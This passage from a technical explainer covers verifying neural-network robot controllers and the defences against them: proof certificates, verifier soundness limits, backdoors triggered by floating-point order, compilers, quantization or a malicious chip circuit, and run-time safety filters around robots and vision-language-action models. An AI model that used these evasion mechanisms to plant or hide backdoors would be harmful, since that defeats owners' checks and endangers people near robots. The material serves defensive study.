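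These sets can become much too large. Suppose the robot faces the station from 300 to 400 cm away. Its next step covers 4% of the distance, or 12 to 16 cm, so the true new range is 288 to 384 cm. A tool that treats the distance and the step as unrelated would subtract the longest step from the shortest distance and the shortest step from the longest distance, and get 284 to 388 cm. The true range has narrowed from 100 cm to 96, but the calculated one has widened to 104. After 108 such steps, the true range would be about 1 cm wide and the calculated one about 69 metres. Real tools therefore keep formulas that link each command to the state that produced it, and split the starting set into smaller ones.

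A Lyapunov function replaces this long calculation with a check of one step. It is a function *V* that is never negative and satisfies

*V*(next state) ≤ *V*(state) − δ

for every state outside the goal, where δ is a fixed positive number. If *V* starts at 30 and δ is 0.2, the robot must reach the goal within 150 steps, as long as it stays in the verified set. Distance alone won't do as *V* for this robot, because when the target is directly to one side, the robot turns before it gets any closer. *V* also has to fall as the robot turns towards its target.

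When *m* = 0, the robot's state does not change, so neither does *V*. No *V* can therefore satisfy the condition inside the trigger square, and a verifier that checks it for every state will fail there.

A barrier certificate proves that the robot stays out of a forbidden area, such as a shelf beside the charger. It is a function that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive everywhere in the forbidden area. The verifier checks that no single step can raise the function's value from 0 or below to above 0, which is also true of a robot that stops moving.

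The owner does not have to trust whoever supplies these functions, because a false one fails the check. The equations of motion must be right, however, because a proof about the wrong equations gives little assurance about the real robot. The assumed timing of commands can also matter. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required range in time, assuming that it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool modelled continuous updates and found that the same controller fails.

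### What a proof covers and what it leaves open

A completed proof rules out every violation of the property inside the verified set, whether it would come from an added branch, six edited weights, poisoned demonstrations or ordinary training error. Because training error alone can cause a violation, a counterexample is not evidence of tampering.

Verification also offers some protection against backdoors that no test can find. A verifier would have to forge a signature to produce a counterexample for the signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed, so in practice it would run out of time. If the backdoor violates the property being checked, the verifier could not prove that property either. An owner who accepts only controllers with a finished proof would therefore reject this one, along with any untampered controller that is too hard to verify.

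This protection requires a sound verifier, one that never declares a false property true. Three of the seven tools in the 2025 competition gave wrong answers or reported violations without a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which offers likely answers instead of proofs, had 55 such results, NeuralSAT had 5 and CORA had 2. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one. In one of the competition's tasks, the designers hid counterexamples from the usual search methods, so the task resembles looking for a backdoor. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would reduce the need to trust large, quickly written tools. A small university team used an AI coding agent to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in 2026.

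Many harmful actions violate none of the properties an owner is likely to write. An arm that puts the wrong object in the right basket can obey every limit on speed, force and position. For the wheeled robot, the owner could require the network's command to stay close to the classical controller's in every state. Kaulen and colleagues describe a similar task, in which a verifier checks that an aircraft taxiing controller stays within a band around a set of linear formulas. The wheeled robot's check could miss a stop 14 cm from the station, because stopping there changes the speed by less than 3 cm per second, which may be within the network's normal error in copying the classical controller. Checking the arrival property would still detect the stop.

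The proof also does not cover inputs outside the verified set. If that set contains coordinates from 0 to 400 cm, an attacker who controls the positioning software could send 9,999 as the trigger. The owner can block this by rejecting out-of-range readings before they reach the network.

Camera images are much harder to handle because nobody can write down the set of pixel values that make up "a kitchen with a red mug in it". A property that covers all possible images is useless because most of them are random noise, and even an untampered policy would fail on some of those. Verifiers therefore usually check small changes to particular images. In one indoor robotics task in the competition, typical camera movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, so an image with a sticker added to the wall is far outside the set being checked.

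In the aircraft taxiing task, an image generator attached to the controller turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings into a picture. The verifier therefore has to cover only these four inputs instead of raw pixels. But the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce. If the generator's training pictures never showed a Post-it note on the runway, the proof will almost certainly not cover one.

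### The size of network that tools can handle

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on up to 3,618 questions, each with a time limit. The limits below are averages calculated from the total time allowed for each task.

| Task in VNN-COMP 2026 | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov check for a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds |
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
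| Aircraft taxiing with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes |
| Image classification by small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image classification by VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes |

The wheeled robot's tampered controller has about 105,000 parameters and five inputs, which puts it between the collision-warning networks and the taxiing controller in size. When the original researchers verified the collision-warning networks, some checks took days and others never finished.

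The tools did not necessarily solve every question in the tasks listed in the table. In the main part of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 questions, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Some questions about the largest network are easy, such as whether changing a single pixel can alter its answer. Harder questions can take too long to settle even for much smaller networks. In a test by the designer of a new image task, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and ran out of time on about 5%, even though he had trained the networks specifically to make such proofs possible.

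Closed-loop verification handles far smaller networks. The controllers in Sasaki and colleagues' competition have at most a thousand neurons. The table shows how long three of the four tools took to prove a property.

| Task | Neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a simple car to a goal within 10 s | 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, ordinary training | 128 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
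| The same task, robust training | 128 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 192 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 512 | no proof | no result | no proof |

The spacecraft's speed limit falls as it approaches its target, much like the limit proposed above for the wheeled robot. It has not yet been proved that the spacecraft stays within this limit for the original range of starting speeds. JuliaReach could prove it only after halving that range. Checking the robot's limit on a single command should be easier than checking the spacecraft's motion over 40 seconds.

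Verification can also be quick because the starting set is small. The simple car starts in a square with sides of 0.05, presumably metres, and its heading varies by 0.01 radians, about half a degree. Covering a floor of 4 by 4 metres and all headings would take 80 × 80 × 628, or about 4 million such sets. At 7.1 seconds each, one computer would need around 330 days for a single goal and starting speed. Larger sets might work in some places, and many computers could share the job, but a proof for a whole warehouse would still take far more computation than a proof for one small starting set.

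In the navigation task, training strongly affected verification time. CORA verified the robustly trained controller about 180 times faster than the other one, which has the same size and job. A buyer could therefore ask the supplier for a controller that is easy to verify, then run the verifier independently. A dishonest supplier gains nothing from agreeing, because the proof has to succeed on the delivered network.

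Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are far too large for current verification tools. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet16 and roughly 90,000 times as many as the small transformers in the VNN-COMP competition, which are closer to it in design. The competition's organisers cite VLAs as a reason to work on verification, but none of the 30 tasks in 2026 includes one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale as a current obstacle, along with the limited range of properties that people can express.

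### Proving that no trigger exists

An owner might prefer a direct proof that a model has no backdoor, especially if nobody can list everything the model must not do. This is harder than proving that the model obeys a speed limit, which is a claim about every input that a single counterexample disproves. The simplest kind of backdoor is a trigger that forces the attacker's answer on every input. To prove that no such trigger exists, a verifier has to show that each possible trigger fails on at least one input.

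The number of possible triggers grows very quickly with the number of shades each pixel can take. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels can take 65,536 forms if each pixel is black or white, and an owner could check them one at a time. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ forms, which is too many to check this way.

Wurm proved that the question is complete for a complexity class one level above that of ordinary verification, so a shortcut that avoids this search in general is unlikely. A method that always answered the question with a manageable number of ordinary verification questions would disprove the widely held belief in complexity theory that the levels of the "polynomial hierarchy" are distinct. The result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to check.

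Wurm's definition is also too strict for most real backdoors, because it requires the trigger to work on every input in the set. None of the triggers in *BadNets* worked on every image, so a proof that no trigger is perfect would not have ruled them out. Wurm reports that Pham and Sun have developed a procedure that covers imperfect triggers. It combines random sampling with bounds on the network's outputs to certify that no patch of a given shape reaches a chosen success rate.

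The result of a search for triggers also depends on which inputs count as possible triggers. Methods such as Neural Cleanse let pixel values vary continuously, whereas a stored image allows only certain values. Wurm constructed a small network that has no trigger among the allowed values but appears to have one if values in between are permitted. He suggests this could explain why such methods sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. It can be at most part of the explanation, because the example is artificial and the TrojAI evaluators found patches that did work on clean networks.

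These results concern classifiers and patches in a fixed position. In a robot arm's camera image, the apparent size, angle and lighting of a box on a table change as the camera moves. Extending the proofs to robots would require accounting for these changes and defining which movements count as the attacker's. A controller with a few measured inputs doesn't need this extension, because a proof that it obeys the speed limit for every input in the verified set also shows that no trigger in that set can make it exceed the limit.

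## Changes between the verified model and the running robot

A verifier proves properties of a mathematical function. Most verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers. The robot runs a program that conversion software made from the model file, using rounded numbers on a particular chip. Where the program and the function differ, the proof may not hold for the robot.

The difference between the verified model and the one running on the robot is normally tiny. But an attacker can design a network whose behaviour depends on that difference, or can tamper with the conversion software or the chip.

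### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store weights and measurements as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 1 is still 1,000, because there is no room for the last digit. The double-precision format has room for 53 binary digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in which a computer works from left to right:

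2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In the first sum, the 1 is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to a number of about nine quadrillion. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains. The result also depends on the number format. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision, which has 24 significant binary digits, and 1 in double precision.

Every neuron adds up a list of products, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and even the number of inputs the network processes at once. Some systems change the order from one run to the next. The model file does not specify the order, because the common exchange format ONNX does not prescribe one, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

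### Ten verifier set-ups and four planted behaviours

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if every property it verifies holds for the network in real-number arithmetic, and practically sound if the program on the robot cannot violate any property it verifies.

Szász and colleagues proved that the usual ways of calculating bounds do not guarantee practical soundness. Suppose a verifier adds 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision. It gets exactly 16,777,218 without rounding, so its upper and lower bounds are both that number. A chip that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the 1s one at a time loses both to rounding and gets 16,777,216, which lies outside the bounds. Checking every order of addition would solve this, but they suspect that the work becomes unmanageable as the sum gets longer.

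In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had ruled this out. Szász and colleagues later planted behaviour that appears only under certain arithmetic. Their original classifier read 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly, but accuracy fell to 0.11% when the planted behaviour was active.

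They ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. They also ran the networks on a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 processor and an Nvidia RTX 4080 Super graphics card. For the order of additions, they tried eight combinations of processor, software library and number of images processed together.

| What activates the behaviour | Verifier set-ups that missed it | Where it appeared |
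|---|---|---|
| Number format | 10 of 10 | In one of the two formats, as designed |
| Order of additions, easy version | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 combinations |
| Order of additions, harder version | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

The number-format result is the most worrying because single and double precision are both in everyday use. Most set-ups still certified 94 to 97 of the 100 images as safe from small changes. The hardest version is weaker evidence because no tested computer added the numbers in the order that activates it. A sound verifier should still have caught it, unless its user could rule out that order.

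Two of the verifiers that missed three of the four behaviours belong to the same software family as α,β-CROWN, the competition winner. Szász and colleagues report that the code they tested ignores rounding errors.

The planted behaviours need very large weights, which the researchers admit are obvious on inspection. An owner could reject any model with weights in the millions, but an attacker might be able to use smaller ones by spreading the effect over several layers.

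Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding errors can make robustness certificates false, with and without an attacker. The tool tested certifies that no small change to an image alters its label, and a formal proof shows that the tool's code is correct. On three normally trained classifiers, a search found no test image whose certificate was false at the usual size of change. After Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 7.9% of the certificates for a harder set of photographs. The alteration reduced the digit classifier's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

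### From labels to wheel speeds

All these tests used classifiers, whose labels can flip when two scores are almost equal. A controller that outputs wheel speeds doesn't choose between scores. If it hasn't been tampered with, a rounding difference of a millionth changes the speed by about a millionth, and a small safety margin in the verified speed limit would allow for that. A controller that chooses from a short list of actions is more like a classifier, because its choice can also flip when two scores are almost equal.

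The planted behaviours would also work in a controller, because its neurons add up products in the same way. In the wheeled robot's controller, the hidden multiplier *m* could be 1 in the verifier's arithmetic and 10 in the robot's. The verifier would then prove that the robot obeys a speed limit that it actually breaks. The first test drive would expose a behaviour triggered by the arithmetic alone, so an attacker would probably also require the robot to be in a particular position. Szász and colleagues suggest a similar combination for images, in which both the number format and one pixel have to match.

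### Compilers that change the model

A compiler converts a model into a fast program for a particular chip. It merges steps and reorders additions, so the program's outputs differ slightly from the model's even when nobody has tampered with the compiler. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) exploited this difference in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*. Their attacker supplies a model in which the tiny change made by an ordinary compiler determines whether certain neurons respond to the trigger.

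The tests covered six image classifiers and three unmodified compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel Xeon processor and an Nvidia RTX 6000 graphics card. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked in 96.6% to 100% of cases. On ordinary images, the original and compiled models gave the same label more than 99.9% of the time. The attack also worked with TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for its graphics processors.

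The researchers also looked for accidental triggers in 100 popular models and found them in 31. These findings are weak evidence about robots that output continuous commands. The search began with images adjusted to lie almost exactly between two labels, and the resulting triggers were large.

Someone who controls the compiler does not need such a delicate design. Chen and colleagues cite ImpNet, an earlier attack that inserts the backdoor during compilation. The supplier's model and its training data are then clean, and a signature on the original model file would not reveal the change.

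### Backdoors that wait for quantization

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 32. Robots increasingly depend on it. In *LiteVLA-Edge*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLA at 32 bits and ran a 4-bit version on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer small enough to fit in a robot. In *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026), a 2-bit version of π0.5 completed 58 of 75 trials on a real arm, compared with 59 for the full version. The two versions are therefore hard to tell apart in ordinary trials, even though nearly every weight has changed.

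An attacker can use these changes because rounding errors do not always cancel out. If quantization rounds weights to whole numbers, three weights of 0.4 add up to 1.2 before rounding and 0 after. The attacker trains the model so that the trigger affects its output only after rounding.

In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the trigger worked on 9% to 29% of images before quantization and 96% to 100% after quantization to 4 bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the experiment at 8 bits and reported a success rate above 90%. The attacker does not need to tamper with the quantization tool. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes backdoors that activate under the default settings of two standard tools, TFLite and PyTorch Mobile. These experiments used image classifiers, and none involved a robot. Similar attacks exist for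 language models.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a repair that needs no retraining. If *W* is the original list of weights and *Q*(*W*) the rounded one, the owner moves the weights a little in the opposite direction,

*W*′ = *W* − α(*Q*(*W*) − *W*)

and then quantizes *W*′. On image classifiers, this reduced attack success to nearly zero with little loss of accuracy. But the procedure picks the best α by measuring attack success, which an owner without examples of the trigger cannot do. It also doesn't cover attacks such as QURA, which alter the quantization tool itself.

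### A backdoor split between model and chip

Some companies order custom chips because they use less power than general-purpose processors. An outside firm may design the chip, and a separate factory, called a foundry, usually makes it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a manufacturer that also receives the model. The manufacturer adjusts up to three neurons so that they reach unusually high values when the trigger is in view. A small circuit on the chip detects those values and changes the network's answer.

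On an ordinary processor, the altered model still correctly classifies images that contain the trigger. A proof about this model could be correct but not apply to the chip.

The researchers tested image classifiers on four datasets. With the malicious circuit, the one-neuron version of the attack succeeded every time, and the three-neuron version succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases. Without the circuit, the success rate was at most 0.6%. The detectors Neural Cleanse and MNTD flagged none of the models. Fine-tuning and pruning left the attack's success rate at about 90% or higher.

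Amgain, Lobo and colleagues used commercial design software to estimate the circuit's size and power use for an older 45-nanometre process, without making a chip. They estimated that the circuit would add at most 0.1% to the chip's area. It would add at most 0.05% to the power use of two of the three designs, and 3.4% to that of the smallest. The researchers argue that normal manufacturing variation would hide such differences, but they did not try any hardware inspection, so the claim that the circuit is undetectable rests on those estimates.

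The attack is also beyond most suppliers, because it requires control of the chip's design or manufacture as well as access to the weights. Amgain and colleagues exclude general-purpose processors, so their attack does not target robots that run on standard graphics processors. In a robot with a custom chip, the circuit could presumably change a motor command as easily as a label. It could also count commands and stay inactive until the robot has worked for months, long after any acceptance test.

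### Verifying the version that will run

Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, removes much of the problem. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, provided no intermediate sum is too large for the format. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) presents a verifier that follows the rounding rules of PyTorch and TensorFlow exactly, so its proofs cover the quantized network instead of the original.

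Fixed-point arithmetic makes the controller harder to design. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) explains that the engineer has to balance range against precision and the risk of overflow. An 8-bit whole number, for example, can hold values from −128 to 127. On a chip that wraps round at the limit, 100 + 50 gives −106, which could make a wheel turn backwards. The verifier also has to rule out such overflows.

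For floating-point networks, Murray adds a bound on the rounding error to the certificate. The check takes a few milliseconds per input and rejected every known false certificate. On five of six models it certified only slightly fewer inputs, but on the sixth the share of inputs certified fell by 27.2 percentage points. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common on robot hardware, it certified no inputs.

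Verifying the program's source code would be more direct, but current tools cannot yet do it reliably. Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 912 problems, including small reinforcement-learning controllers, with up to 900 seconds of processor time for each. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. Among the tools that gave no wrong answers, ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, solved the most problems, at 162. Even a correct proof about source code would not protect against a tampered compiler or chip.

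### Fixing the order of additions

A verifier can be practically sound if the robot always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier matches that order, the number format and the rounding exactly. This is hard to do efficiently for large models. *TAO* (2025) reports that software libraries with reproducible results take considerable engineering work and run more slowly. It proposes accepting small differences within limits calculated for each operation, which would suit checking someone else's computation better than it would suit a proof.

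The wheeled robot can run its network's operations in a fixed order with almost no penalty. The tampered network needs roughly 210,000 operations per command, or about a million per second, and a cheap processor can do these one after another.

### Testing the deployed program and building it twice

An owner can also run the converted program and the original model on the same inputs and compare their outputs. This finds conversion errors and any tampering that affects normal driving. It would have missed the compiler attack, in which the two versions agreed on almost every ordinary image.

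If a neural network has few inputs, its owner can round their values and test every possible combination. Jia and Rinard (2021) propose this for aircraft collision-avoidance controllers in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. They round the inputs before the network receives them and run the tests on the same software and hardware that the aircraft will use. Because the arithmetic is the same, rounding errors in the network's calculations cannot invalidate the result. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extended the idea to whole encounters between aircraft and found cases in which the original controller fails.

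The earlier estimate of five hours to test all 9.2 trillion of the wheeled robot's inputs assumed a graphics processor. On the robot's own chip, the test would take about six years if the chip sustains 10¹⁰ operations per second. Rounding the inputs to 2 cm and 2 degrees would cut that time by a factor of 32, and ten identical boards running in parallel could then finish in about a week. The test would still miss a chip that starts misbehaving only after months.

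Converting the model with two independent tools makes it easier to notice if one has been tampered with. The owner has to compare the two programs' commands within a tolerance, because even untampered compilers produce programs that differ bit by bit. The second conversion adds engineering work, and testing both programs takes twice the computation.

In one test by Chen and colleagues, a backdoor designed for one combination of compiler and processor worked 99.79% of the time on that combination and about 10.8% of the time, roughly chance, on five others. The targeted build and another build of the same model would therefore give different outputs, but only on inputs that contain the trigger. An owner who doesn't know the trigger would have to run both builds on the robot and stop it when their commands differ.

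Even then, both builds may have the same backdoor. One of the compiler backdoors worked in every combination tested. In *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024), backdoors designed for one quantization method were usually much less effective under another, but one still succeeded 83.6% of the time. Two builds that run on the same chip are also exposed to any malicious circuit in it, so the second would need to run on a processor from a different manufacturer.

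There is no tested remedy yet for a custom chip. Amgain and colleagues suggest design tools that compare the compiled model with the chip's layout. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, recommends inspecting the finished chip and monitoring the network's internal signals while it runs, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*.

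## Safety limits applied while the robot runs

A malicious circuit in a custom chip could get past most of the checks described so far. The owner can still limit the damage by putting a safety filter, a separate and simpler component, between the controller and the motors. The filter checks each command while the robot runs and overrides any that are dangerous. It works the same way whether the cause is a backdoor, a training error or a faulty chip.

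A robot still needs safety limits applied while it runs, even if its policy was trained to respect such limits. *PNAct* (2025) describes a backdoor in a policy trained this way. The policy chooses safe actions in normal states and unsafe ones when the trigger is present.

### Switching to a simple backup

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running machine. It pairs a complex controller that does the job well with a much simpler backup that can at least keep the machine safe. At every step, a switch checks whether the backup could still recover after the complex controller's next command. If it could, the command goes through, and otherwise the backup takes over.

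The switch has to act early. A backup that brakes, for example, must take over while the robot can still stop before hitting a wall. Engineers therefore work out in advance which states the backup can always recover from. They only have to analyse the backup, the switch and the robot's physics, so the complex controller can be a VLA that is far too large to verify.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) names several other types of safety filter. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe. Model-predictive shielding simulates the backup controller a short time ahead before allowing each command. Control barrier functions adjust the command, which avoids an abrupt change of controller.

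### The smallest change that keeps the robot safe

A control barrier function *h* is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. (Apart from the reversed sign, it resembles the barrier certificates that a verifier checks in advance.) The filter accepts a command only if

*ḣ* ≥ −α*h*

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* would change and α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach it. At the edge *h* is 0, so it may not fall any further. If the controller's command breaks this rule, the filter sends the nearest command that obeys it.

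Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall and must stay at least 0.2 metres away from it. Its distance from the wall is *d*, its speed is *v*, and its strongest braking is *b* = 2 m/s². It needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so a suitable barrier function is

*h* = *d* − 0.2 − *v*²/(2*b*)

which is the room left over after an emergency stop. If the robot accelerates at a rate *a*, then *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *va*/*b*. Putting this into the inequality and solving for *a* gives

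*a* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

The table shows the limit at a speed of 1 metre per second with α = 1 per second.

| Distance from the wall | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 m | 2.0 m | +2 m/s² | Speed up |
| 1.45 m | 1.0 m | 0 | Hold its speed |
| 0.95 m | 0.5 m | −1 m/s² | Brake at half strength or harder |
| 0.45 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | Brake fully |

At 0.95 metres from the wall, the filter replaces a controller command of +2 m/s² with −1 m/s², but leaves a command of −1.5 m/s² unchanged. If full braking starts at 0.45 metres, the robot travels another 0.25 metres and stops exactly 0.2 metres from the wall.

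The calculation assumes that the filter acts continuously. At five commands a second, this robot travels 0.2 metres between commands, so a real filter needs a wider margin or must run faster than the controller.

The assumed braking strength also has to be right. On a wet floor, the robot might brake at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². If it were still moving at 1 m/s when it was 0.45 metres from the wall, it would need 0.5 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 0.3 m/s.

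### A filter on the wheeled robot

Younesi and colleagues did not test any defence against their hidden multiplier *m*, but their equations imply that a speed filter would limit its effect. A filter with its own distance sensor could enforce the speed limit from the verification example, which is 5 cm per second, plus 0.3 cm per second for each centimetre of clear distance ahead. At 14 cm from the station, it would cut both wheel speeds to about a third of their commanded values, and the robot would approach slightly fast instead of surging.

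If the filter reduced only the forward speed, the robot would still turn ten times too fast.

When the robot leaves the station for the opposite corner, the filter cuts the tampered controller's commanded speed from about 10 metres per second to about 1.5. The filter does not change the normal controller's commands on any straight approach, because that controller's speed in metres per second is only 0.2 times the distance to its target in metres, and the target is never beyond the obstacle.

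The filter does not prevent *m* = 0, because *ḣ* is 0 when the robot stands still, and this satisfies the inequality in every safe state. The robot would remain safe but sit 9 cm short of the charger until its battery ran out.

A timer could catch this. If the robot hasn't docked within, say, 30 seconds, the timer could hand control to the classical controller that the network copies, which is two short equations. The timer would also go off when a person blocked the way, so the classical controller's commands should pass through the same filter. Since the classical controller does everything the network does, the owner of this robot might reasonably drop the network. A policy that works from camera images usually has no classical controller that could replace it.

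Where the filter runs also matters. The attacker that Younesi and colleagues describe can add components to the robot's control software, and could also tamper with a filter that runs in that software and is updated through the same channel. A filter on its own processor, directly before the motors, is much harder to reach.

### Stop and speed functions on industrial robots

Industrial robots already have independent limits of this kind. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for them, requires an emergency stop that a person can press and a protective stop that devices such as light curtains and laser scanners can trigger. The emergency stop must take priority over all other controls. For functions like these, the standard generally calls for a design that still works after any single fault, which usually means duplicated circuits or a dedicated safety controller. It also limits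 the arm to 250 mm per second in reduced-speed manual mode. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless warehouse trucks, includes requirements for detecting people in their path.

A robot that shares a space with people can monitor its distance from them and stop in time. The robot in the braking example covers 0.35 metres before it stops if its safety system needs 0.1 seconds to react and braking takes another 0.5 seconds. The rules normally assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, which adds 0.96 metres in the same 0.6 seconds. The robot therefore has to begin its stop when the person is about 1.3 metres away, plus an allowance for measurement errors.

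A backdoored network can't disable these functions if they run on separate hardware. But their reliability ratings mainly cover accidental faults, so a high rating doesn't mean the safety controller is protected against deliberate reprogramming.

These functions also cover only harm that engineers can specify and sensors can measure. Zhang and colleagues backdoored industrial arms so that they dropped screws, which these functions would not have prevented.

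Researchers have tried to cover harms that are harder to measure by training the filter on camera images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* gives the example of a robot lifting an open bag. One learned filter prevents a spill, but also stops the robot from lifting the bag. According to the paper, a filter whose limit comes from a classifier that only sorts situations into safe and failed can't measure how risky an action is until the last moment. The paper's method learns a smoother measure of safety from the same kind of labels. A learned filter also needs data and usually a world model, and an attacker could tamper with either, just as they could tamper with the controller's.

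### Filters around vision-language-action models

A filter for a robot arm in a kitchen has to find the obstacles before it can calculate *h*. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS that uses pretrained vision models for this. One model takes the instruction and an image of the scene and identifies the single object most likely to be in the way. Another locates that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its position and shape. AEGIS then encloses the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and uses the gap between them as *h*.

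The researchers added obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, at two levels of difficulty, and ran each of the 32 scenarios 50 times. The table shows the results for π0.5 with and without the filter.

| Tasks | Runs with a collision, no filter | Runs with a collision, AEGIS | Task success, no filter | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.0% | 32.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 80.0% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
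| Object | 82.0% | 28.7% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 83.5% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Task success mostly rose with the filter, because an arm that knocks over an obstacle often blocks its own way to the target, but it fell by eight points on the longest tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, where the policy behaves erratically and may not recover. The correction takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle.

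The safety proof for AEGIS holds only if the filter identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Collisions still occurred in 31% of runs, and Hu and colleagues attribute most of them to errors in finding or measuring the obstacle. For instance, AEGIS discards the most distant 20% of the measured points as noise, which can make an obstacle seem smaller than it is. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things. Two newer papers address this gap. *VLPSA* (2026) uses a filter for the robot's full body, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) uses one that also deals with moving obstacles. Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, but they show those results in a video without success rates.

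*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) compares AEGIS with a newer method on the same benchmark. Averaged over eight scenarios from the Object tasks, collisions fell from 25% of runs with AEGIS to 16% with the newer method, and task success rose from 80% to 86%. Runs with the newer method were also about 50% longer. In one scenario they averaged 484 steps, whereas Hu and colleagues stopped these tasks after 300, so the newer method apparently had more time to succeed. But in one scenario, the newer method collided in 54% of runs and AEGIS in 22%.

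VLAs often choose several actions at a time, and a filter that corrects each one separately can make the arm jitter. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) therefore applies the barrier condition to a whole batch of actions. In one example, the arm moves smoothly around a bottle and completes its task.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the VLA's own attention, which indicates the parts of an image that most influence the model. This is questionable if the owner does not trust the VLA, because the filter would depend on information from the model it is supposed to restrain.

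Hu et al. and English et al. tested ordinary policies, and nobody seems to have put such a filter around a deliberately backdoored VLA. The barrier condition applies to any command, so in principle it restrains a backdoored policy too. But the collision rate could be higher than with an ordinary policy, whose collisions are accidental, because an attacker could aim for situations in which the filter tends to miss objects.

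### Cleaning what the policy observes

Other run-time defences try to stop the trigger from reaching the policy. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that first records the policy's observations in surroundings known to be free of triggers and finds the directions in which they vary. During use, the method removes any part of an observation that lies in the other directions.

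Suppose each observation consists of two numbers, and the second is always 0 in the clean runs. The method then sets the second number to 0 in every later observation. If the trigger is a 255 in that position, this removes it and leaves the first number unchanged.

One of their two experiments closely resembles this example. An agent plays the Atari game Boxing by reading 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger puts 255 into a byte that is otherwise always 0. With about two dozen clean samples, the cleaned policy played as well with the trigger as it normally did without it. In Breakout, where each observation is a stack of images totaling 28,224 pixels, the method needed tens of thousands of samples.

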